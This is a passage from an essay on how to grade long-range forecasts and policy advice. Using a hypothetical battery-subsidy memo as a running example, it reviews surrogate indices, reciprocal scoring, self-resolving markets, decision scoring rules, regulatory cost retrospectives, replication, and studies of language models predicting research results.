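The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. Someone who assumed the effect of the first six quarters would last would have overestimated the long-run effect by more than 80%. After the same six quarters, the index gave an almost exact estimate of the long-run effect.

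The test makes the method look better than it is, for two reasons. The first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average, so part of the outcome was already known. It is also clear only in hindsight that six quarters were enough. An evaluator who had stopped after three would have reported an effect a third too small. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of proxies that have matched long-term results in several studies. That seems feasible for job programmes, but there may never be enough cases for national battery industries.

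### When the proxy misleads

The method's key assumption is that the policy affects the outcome only through the proxies. Once we know a pupil's test scores and background, knowing the class size must not improve our prediction of graduation. This fails if small classes also make pupils more persistent in ways that the tests don't measure. The method also assumes that scores predict graduation equally well in both groups of pupils, and that the experiment itself is sound. We can't test the key assumption with the two datasets, because neither includes both class size and graduation.

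*Estimating long-term treatment effects* checks the index against the real results of nine long-running trials in development economics. On average, the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because some proxies were missing. Although biased, it was more precise than the real long-term estimates, with standard errors about half as large. The evidence did not show whether the bias grows with the time between proxy and outcome, which is the most important question for someone with a forecast for 2035.

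A proxy can even move in the opposite direction from the long-term outcome. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, describes an experiment in which Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, and posts appeared on their screens about 0.4% more often. Anyone using these first-month results as a proxy would have removed the filters, but after two years the same users were less active than the others.

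Data from ordinary users can mislead in the same way. People with a lot of free time click more this month and are more likely to be active next year, but getting everybody to click more doesn't give them more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that such hidden differences can distort the estimate even if the whole effect passes through the proxies.

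The workshop's participants nevertheless thought reversals were rare and overrepresented in the published literature because they are interesting. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the benefit of running more and shorter tests probably outweighs the loss of reliability. That makes sense for a company that tests thousands of small changes, but less sense for a ministry that decides on a battery subsidy once. Two months is also a short time. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

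The battery memo could get a wrong grade for a similar reason. Suppose the 60% comes from countries where factories grew without a subsidy. Subsidized factories may close when the subsidy ends, so the correct probability after 10 gigawatt-hours of new capacity might be 35%. The memo's interim gain would then be −0.11 bits instead of 0.27. The factories would have been built as the adviser predicted, but the forecast for 2035 would look worse than the baseline.

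### Forecasting other forecasters

Some questions have no good proxy. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) calls proxies for human extinction elusive and recommends scoring forecasters against one another. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains how. The organizer divides people with good forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they come.

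Someone who expects the other group to search hard for the truth will usually do best by doing the same. But the groups can also win by agreeing on an answer that took little effort. Suppose three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They would say zero without research, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, none can do better by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, only 500 million remains a stable answer.

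Private knowledge is another difficulty. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article and they share what they find, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large groups don't help with knowledge that only one person could have, such as what a minister said in private.

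In a first experiment, 1,284 people answered ten questions about outcomes less than four weeks away, such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers promised one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean. Lower values mean smaller errors.

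| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error of the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the panel were as accurate on the central forecast as those who tried to match reality, and slightly less accurate on the whole range. Both groups clearly beat the lottery group. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people to forecast well. It doesn't show that the score identifies the most accurate forecasters, or that the method works over ten years, when the panel may know little.

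The second study shows that forecasters can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how thirteen policies would change the number. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the United States reported almost 379,000. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, but almost 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year.

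The teams had used published epidemiological models and news reports, so they probably shared some of their mistakes. A participant who privately expected 379,000 deaths would have earned less by saying so. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the differences were small on average. The teams' ranking of policies may be useful even though their totals were wrong. For example, later research also found bans on large gatherings to be among the weaker measures, but it gave less support to stay-at-home orders, which the teams had considered the best single policy.

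### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a version in which participants take turns. Each sees all earlier forecasts, adds what they know and gives a new probability. After each forecast, there is a fixed chance that the market ends. The final forecast then replaces the outcome, because the last participant has seen the most information. The last few participants get a flat fee, since they might otherwise profit by misleading the final forecaster.

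Everyone else is paid the interim gain, with the previous participant's forecast as the baseline and the final forecast as *r*. Suppose the forecast for new factory capacity stands at 40%, a participant raises it to 69%, and the market ends at 75%. The participant earns 0.75 × 0.79 − 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.35 bits. If the market had ended at 35%, they would have lost 0.34 bits. If all the participants repeat the first forecast, they earn nothing, which removes one incentive for the lazy agreements that threaten reciprocal scoring.

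Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that participants are fully rational, start from the same prior beliefs and have independent evidence. In practice they often read the same things. Suppose three participants start from even odds, and each has evidence that is right 80% of the time. If the evidence is independent and all of it is favourable, the correct forecast is

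0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98%

If all three have read the same consultant's report, the correct forecast is still 80%. Participants who don't realize this will push the market to 98% and be paid for it. Participants in an ordinary market can make the same mistake, but those who were overconfident eventually lose money once the outcome is known.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, compares a self-settling market to a bubble with no fundamental value and sees no reason to expect it to work. That seems too harsh, since the proof does give a reason, but there is hardly any evidence from practice. The review mentions a market that correctly predicted whether scientific findings would replicate in 75% of cases. Because the replications took much longer than planned, the organizers paid traders according to the final prices. The traders had believed that real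 results would decide their payments, so the market's accuracy is weak evidence of how they would behave if they knew that final prices would decide them.

A grader using either method for a memo should choose people who rely on different evidence, such as battery engineers and trade economists. Agreement between two groups means more if they had different reasons for it.

### Testing on the past

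A grader can look at analyses from 2015, whose outcomes are already known, instead of waiting for 2035. The graded intelligence reports and AI scenarios show that this is possible. The results describe the people and methods of 2015, though, and advisers may have changed both since then. Anyone who extracts the predictions today also knows what happened.

Testing a language model on events after its training data ends partly avoids the problem of hindsight, because the model has not seen the outcomes. Forecasters call this a backtest. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained a model on events up to April 2025 and tested it on events from May to August of that year. The developer of the underlying model had not published a training cutoff, so the paper relied on that model's release date. The model's own answers about its cutoff varied, and were most often October 2023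 or June 2024.

Long-range forecasts are hard to backtest because a backtest can only cover the time since the model's training data ends, which in this case was a few months. A ten-year backtest in 2026 would require a capable model trained only on information from 2016 or earlier. Keeping later information out of its training text would be hard, and outcomes can also leak through search results. Such backtests also go out of date quickly, since each new model's training data already includes the answers to the old questions.

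Training on near events did make the model's long-term predictions more consistent. A forecaster's probabilities are consistent if they don't contradict one another, as they would if the forecaster rated an event less likely to happen by 2040 than by 2035. Anyone can check this without waiting for the outcome, and a memo that fails the check must be wrong somewhere. But passing is weak evidence of accuracy, because a set of forecasts can be consistent even if every forecast in it is too optimistic.

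### Judging the text while waiting

Another option is to look for signs of accuracy in the text itself. Marcoci and colleagues showed that a panel of readers can agree on how well a report meets the US intelligence agencies' standards, but they did not show whether reports with high marks make better predictions. Manger and van der Weide tested this on 105 reports by analysts in training in the Dutch armed forces. Two raters practised on the same reports, then divided the rest between them and marked each one on seven of the standards, such as explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. The researchers then checked whether the predicted events had happened.

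Reports with higher marks had better (lower) Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.36. Squared, this suggests that the marks account for about 13% of the differences in how the reports ranked by accuracy. Four of the seven standards, including the description of sources and the analysis of alternatives, had no detectable relationship with the Brier score. The link was stronger when Manger and van der Weide counted only whether a forecast was on the right side of 50%.

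About a quarter of the reports gave their event an even chance, and these received lower marks than the reports with successful forecasts. Only 28% of those events happened. Some of the trainees may have chosen "even chance" because they had not done enough work to say more, so a memo full of even chances deserves some suspicion.

Even the correlation of −0.36 may overstate how closely the marks are related to accuracy. Reports from 2021 had unusually low marks and failed twice as often as the average, and Manger and van der Weide attribute the failures mainly to how uncertain that year was. That year could account for part of the correlation even if rigour and accuracy were unrelated. The raters also marked many of the reports years after publication, and may have remembered what happened.

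Karvetski and colleagues found that a text's length was a poor guide to its accuracy, but that extreme confidence was a warning sign. If a grader rewarded or penalized such features, authors would quickly learn to adapt, since adding a section on alternatives, for example, is much easier than improving a forecast.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

Many analyses contain both near and distant predictions. If an adviser has been right about the next two years, that may be little evidence that the minister should trust the forecast for 2035. Suppose, for example, that one forecaster thinks a country's borders have a 1% chance of changing each year, and another thinks 3%.

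| Period | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Expected lead of the first, if right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 3% | 0.013 bits |
| 25 years | 22% | 53% | 0.29 bits |

Both expect the borders to stay the same over one year and will almost certainly get nearly perfect scores. They disagree about whether the borders are more likely than not to change within 25 years. About 22 independent one-year questions provide as much evidence as a single 25-year question.

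Very few studies have waited years to check forecasts against outcomes. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose things that seldom change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but not changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help with long-range forecasts on some subjects, but a good record on one subject is a poor reason to trust someone on another.

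The political experts in Tetlock's earlier research did worst on long-term forecasts, but Tetlock and Mellers note that people with strong theoretical convictions who did not feel accountable for their forecasts also typically did poorly. Some of the apparent effect of looking further ahead may come from such habits, which a ministry could change.

A more recent test compares near-term accuracy with opinions about the far future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters, particularly about AI in the long run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly changed either group's views.

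By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. This doesn't show which group to believe about the long run, but it removes one argument for the calmer view, that superforecasters must be right about distant risks because they are better at forecasting in general.

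The groups did differ on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to the scores language models later achieved on three tests.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 bits |
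| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 bits |

Both groups had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts finished 4.1 bits ahead across the three tests, but faster progress in language models caused all three results, so they count as little more than one success. This is a reason to give the experts more weight on how fast AI will improve over the next few years. It is a much weaker reason to trust them on whether AI will be dangerous, because someone can be right about the speed of progress and still be wrong about its consequences.

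## How can recommendations and claims about causes be settled?

In sentence (c) of the battery memo, the adviser warns that producers will move abroad if the ministry withdraws the subsidy. If the minister follows the advice and keeps the subsidy, the forecast is void, meaning nobody can score it, so the warning can be tested only if the minister rejects the advice.

An adviser who knows this can exaggerate without penalty. Suppose the adviser believes there is a 40% chance that producers would leave, but writes 90%. If the minister keeps the subsidy because of the higher number, the forecast can't be tested. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes the same problem among traders who bet on the consequences of decisions. Markets on options that nobody chooses are void, so a misleading bet there costs the trader nothing.

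### A correct conditional forecast can mislead

Suppose instead that the ministry withdraws the subsidy and the producers leave. The forecast was right, but the withdrawal may not have caused them to leave. Governments may withdraw a subsidy when producers are already leaving, because there is less to protect. The numbers in this table are invented.

| State of the industry | Chance of this state | Chance that the ministry withdraws the subsidy | Chance that producers leave with the subsidy | Without it |
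|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 70% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Already declining | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% |

In both states, withdrawing the subsidy makes departure 10 percentage points more likely. But the ministry mostly withdraws it from a declining industry, so the conditional probabilities are much further apart:

- If the ministry withdraws the subsidy: (0.07 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.9) / 0.25 = 70%
- If the ministry keeps it: (0.63 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 0.8) / 0.75 = 21%

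An adviser who gives these two forecasts is perfectly calibrated, but a minister who takes the 49-point gap between them as the subsidy's effect will overestimate that effect almost fivefold. This error could reverse the decision. If the subsidy costs 200 million and losing the producers would cost a billion, the subsidy is worth keeping only if it lowers the chance of their departure by at least 20 points.

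If the minister decided by tossing a coin, the state of the industry would no longer affect the decision. Producers would leave in 41% of cases without the subsidy and 31% with it, and the gap of 10 percentage points would equal the true effect. A more practical remedy is to narrow the condition, for example to "if the ministry withdraws the subsidy while the factories' order books are full". The forecasts for a healthy industry are 20% without the subsidy and 10% with it, which gives the same gap. But this works only if the adviser knows everything that influences both the ministry's decision and the producers', and can write it into the condition.

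### Why honest advice needs some chance of every option

Randomness also helps keep advisers honest. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire one of two developers and asks experts how likely each is to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert who agrees with the forecast for B but believes A's chance is 70% can earn a reward by improving the forecast for whichever developer is hired.

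Suppose the expert is scored by information gain over the earlier forecast. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert scores zero, because the earlier forecast for B was already right. If the expert claims that B has only a 65% chance, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert can expect to score 0.03 bits. The false forecast about B is never scored, because B isn't hired.

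Chen and colleagues solve this with a decision scoring rule, which accounts for how likely each option was to be chosen. In the simplest version, the manager picks by lottery. For example, the developer who seems better might have a 95% chance of getting the job and the other a 5% chance. The manager then divides the expert's ordinary score by the chosen developer's probability of being picked.

| | Expected gain from the forecast for A | Expected gain from the forecast for B | Total |
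|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | 0.05 × 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 bits |
| Expert who says 65% for B | 0.95 × 0.03 / 0.95 = 0.03 | 0.05 × (−0.08) / 0.05 = −0.08 | −0.05 bits |

The chances cancel out, so the expert can't gain by steering the manager's choice and loses by misreporting.

Economists and computer scientists had looked for a way to do without the lottery. Othman and Sandholm showed that if several experts forecast in turn and the manager always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for all of them. Chen and colleagues extended this to any decision that gives some option no chance of being chosen. Two experts who disagree only about that option would expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can give each of them a reason to report their own belief.

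With the lottery, the manager must sometimes take the option that looks worse, and the rewards grow as that option's chance shrinks. At a chance of 1%, the rule multiplies scores by 100. The proof also assumes that experts don't care which option the manager takes, but an adviser who has argued for the battery subsidy for years probably does.

No minister will end a national subsidy because of a 5% lottery, but a ministry that decides on hundreds of small grants could decide a few of them at random and score its advisers on the results.

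### Trying the policy on part of an industry

For larger decisions, the ministry can design the policy so that its effect can be measured later. *How to Design Rules for Ex-Post Evaluation* (Kay and Migueis, 2025) describes several ways to do this with financial regulation. A rule can apply only to firms above a certain size, so that researchers can compare them with slightly smaller firms. It can also start at different times for different firms, or begin as a pilot. The US tax authority staggered its stimulus payments during the Great Recession, which allowed researchers to compare people who had received the money with people who were still waiting.

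In 2014, Kay and other colleagues studied a law that reduced some banks' income from card payments but exempted other banks based on a size threshold. Compared with the exempt banks, the affected banks lost a lot of card income but made up more than 90% of it through higher fees on deposits. Without the exempt banks for comparison, it would have been hard to tell how much of the rise in fees the law caused.

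Each design has weaknesses. When a rule applies only above a size threshold, firms may stay small to avoid it, and other rules may start at the same threshold. In a staggered start, the comparison group usually comes under the rule within a year or two, so the comparison can't measure long-term effects. Firms may also react before a rule applies to them. If battery producers expect the subsidy to end everywhere, some may leave regions that still have it, and the comparison will understate the effect.

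The adviser could replace sentence (c) with a prediction about a difference. Suppose the ministry draws lots to decide which 20 of 40 plants lose the subsidy first, and the adviser predicts that the share of plants closing within two years will be at least 10 points higher among those 20. An outsider can settle this by counting closures. But if 4 plants close in that group and 2 in the other, the difference of 10 points has a standard error of about 11 points. The prediction would be correct, but it would be weak evidence about the subsidy's effect, so testing a causal claim also requires enough cases.

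### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can change the outcome. If the memo's warning leaks, battery producers may conclude that the industry has no future and leave even though the ministry keeps the subsidy. Or the warning may scare the government into offering them more money, so they stay.

This can break a proper scoring rule. Suppose producers have a 20% chance of leaving if the memo says 0%, an 80% chance if it says 100%, and a chance in between for other forecasts, rising in a straight line. Only a forecast of 50% matches its own consequences, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. A forecast of 100% has an expected score of

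0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20

and a forecast of 0% gets the same. The adviser therefore scores better by exaggerating in either direction, and one of the exaggerations drives producers away.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) discusses asking for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. If the forecasts influence events only through those actions, they can't influence the outcome once the action is fixed. But the forecaster can still steer the choice of action with dishonest forecasts, like the expert who misjudged developer B on purpose. Sealing the forecasts until the deadline avoids both problems but makes them useless to the minister. A grader can at least give more weight to predictions that the memo's readers can't influence, such as the world price of lithium.

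### "It almost happened"

When a forecast fails, its author may reply that the event almost happened or will still happen later. Tetlock and Mellers think these defences can be justified, and give the example of a clash between Chinese and Japanese forces that didn't happen but easily could have.

Authors can make both defences testable by stating in advance what would count. The adviser could write that producers will have "almost" left if at least two of them apply for building permits abroad, and give this a probability. The applications would then work like a proxy outcome. For the timing defence, the adviser could give a 20% chance that producers leave by 2029 and a 35% chance that they leave by 2032. An adviser who gave only the 2029 forecast can't later claim credit for a departure after that date.

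Bad luck becomes a less believable excuse as an author's misses accumulate. If an author gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, and those probabilities are right, three or fewer will happen only about 1% of the time. A grader who gives credit for near misses should also deduct credit for predictions that only just came true, though authors rarely ask for that.

### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

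Policy analyses often include a number that someone can check years later. US agencies must estimate what a major regulation will cost before they issue it. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared such estimates with later assessments for 28 rules. The agencies had overestimated the total cost for 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

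Estimates of the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed, however, were often accurate for rules from the US environmental and workplace safety agencies, and were too high about as often as too low. For rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, these estimates were consistently too high, partly because firms invented cheaper methods. Many of the errors in total cost came from misjudging how much a rule would achieve. For example, some firms did not comply, which lowered both the cost and the benefit.

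*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), the working version of the study, counts an estimate as accurate if the later figure is within 25% of it or within the agency's own error range. It also gives a hypothetical example in which one outcome supports three verdicts.

| | Predicted | Actual | Verdict on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 100 | 200 | |
| Emissions per plant, before and after | 100 and 25 | 50 and 25 | |
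| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 | Too high |
| Total cost | $20 million | $20 million | Accurate |
| Cost per unit of emissions removed | $2,667 | $4,000 | Too low |

Industry, environmentalists and the agency could each choose the row that suits them. Settlement criteria written beforehand would say which one counts.

Even then, the "actual" cost is partly an estimate, because researchers can observe what firms spent under the rule but have to assume what they would have spent without it. If a factory was going to replace its old boiler anyway, for example, the rule did not cause that expense.

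The count of 14 against 3 doesn't prove that agencies are biased either. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $50 million and a 20% chance of costing $300 million. Its expected cost is $100 million, and an agency that publishes this number will overestimate the cost of four out of five such rules. A grader would have to compare the average estimated cost with the average actual cost, not just count the errors.

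Later reviews broadly agree with the early one. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) made 34 comparisons of estimates with outcomes in nine case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2023) examined 28 studies of 13 environmental regulations to find out why predictions and outcomes differ. For nearly 70% of the regulations, firms complied in substantially different ways than the agency expected. An agency can therefore predict the total correctly but be wrong about how firms will react, and a grader who checks only the total will miss this error.

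### Repeating the experiment

A research claim usually describes something that has already happened, such as the result of an experiment. Other researchers can test it later by repeating the experiment, which is called a replication. If they fix the sample size, the measure and the statistical test beforehand, the claim "this effect is real" becomes the prediction "the new study will find a significant effect in the same direction". Traders can bet on that prediction in a prediction market, and the price serves as a forecast.

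A replication can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that an effect exists. The new study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 2.5% chance of finding one in the same direction by luck. The reader should then forecast success with a probability of

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 72%

If the replication succeeds, the reader can be almost certain that the effect exists. If it fails, the probability that the effect exists falls only to 0.18 / 0.2775 = 65%, so the claim remains uncertain even though the bet has been settled.

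### Could an outsider have predicted the result?

A correct research claim may still tell readers little if they could have guessed it. To measure this, someone has to forecast the result without seeing it, and language models now make such baseline forecasts easy to obtain. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 predicted the effects in one large behavioural study about as well as 119 experts did.

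*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test in which participants see two versions of a paper's abstract, one with a substantially changed result, and pick the original. Language models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were also using the background and methods. But choosing between two results is easier than predicting one from scratch, and a model may succeed partly by knowing what neuroscientists tend to publish.

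Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better in experiments. A model trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 77% of 1,585 new ones, while models of the time without this training were right on near 50%. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system was right on 64.4% and the majority vote of five experts on 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. In a similar test with 11,488 pairs, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model to 77.1% accuracy, while GPT-5 without such training reached 61.1%.

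Newer tests require predictions of the size of an effect. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could predict the effects of 269 changes to machine-learning programs on the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated large effects. When the real improvement was 2 standard deviations, Opus typically predicted 1.2.

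Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had models forecast effects from the plans that economists register before running a study, then compared the forecasts with results published after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On an exam whose marks have a standard deviation of 10, that is about half a mark. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero.

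Most of the predictions in the plans could not be settled. Models drew 14,103 questions from the plans of 39 papers, but only 1,459, from 36 of the papers, had a result that matched closely enough and passed the other checks. Researchers often plan more comparisons than they report, so even a detailed plan doesn't guarantee an answer.

Vivalt concludes from the small errors that if a model can forecast a study's results this well, the study may add little. A grader could score a study by recording a model's forecast beforehand, then measuring how much better the study's finding predicts a replication than the forecast does. A surprising finding would score highly only if the replication confirmed it. Ning and colleagues found that it is still unconfirmed whether an AI agent's explanation of a planned experiment also helps anyone forecast its result.

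Models are a weaker baseline in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The experts could tell which results they were likely to predict correctly. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the results. Vivalt's models, by contrast, gave wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict. Most of them are newer than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the models *SciPredict* tested, but the difference in subject may matter as much as the difference in age.

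### Which claims can be settled?

The battery memo could contain all of these claims.

| Claim | Can it be settled? |
|---|---|
| "Factories will add at least 10 gigawatt-hours by the end of 2029." | Yes |
| "If the ministry withdraws the subsidy, producers will leave." | Only if the ministry withdraws it, and then only as a forecast, not as a claim about the cause |
| "Plants that lose the subsidy by lot will close more often than the others." | Yes, including the cause, if there are enough plants |
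| "The subsidy created 3,000 jobs." | In part, because the answer depends on what would have happened without it |
| "An earlier study showed that such subsidies raise investment." | In part, by repeating the study, though the effect may differ in another country |
| "Producers would have left if the minister had ignored this memo." | No |
| "Secure supplies are worth a higher price." | No, because it is a value judgment |
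| "The ministry should keep the subsidy." | In part, because it combines predictions with value judgments |

An adviser can make more of a recommendation testable by stating what would change it. Given the costs assumed earlier, the adviser could write that the ministry should keep the subsidy only if withdrawing it raises the chance that the producers leave by at least 20 percentage points. If a trial with a lottery then suggests an effect of 10 points, the adviser has to give up the recommendation or argue that losing the producers would cost more than a billion.

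If the minister heeds a warning, the best remaining test is a similar case elsewhere. If another country has already announced the end of its battery subsidy, the adviser can predict how many producers will leave that country within two years. An accurate forecast would support the reasoning behind sentence (c), although it couldn't show what would have happened at home.
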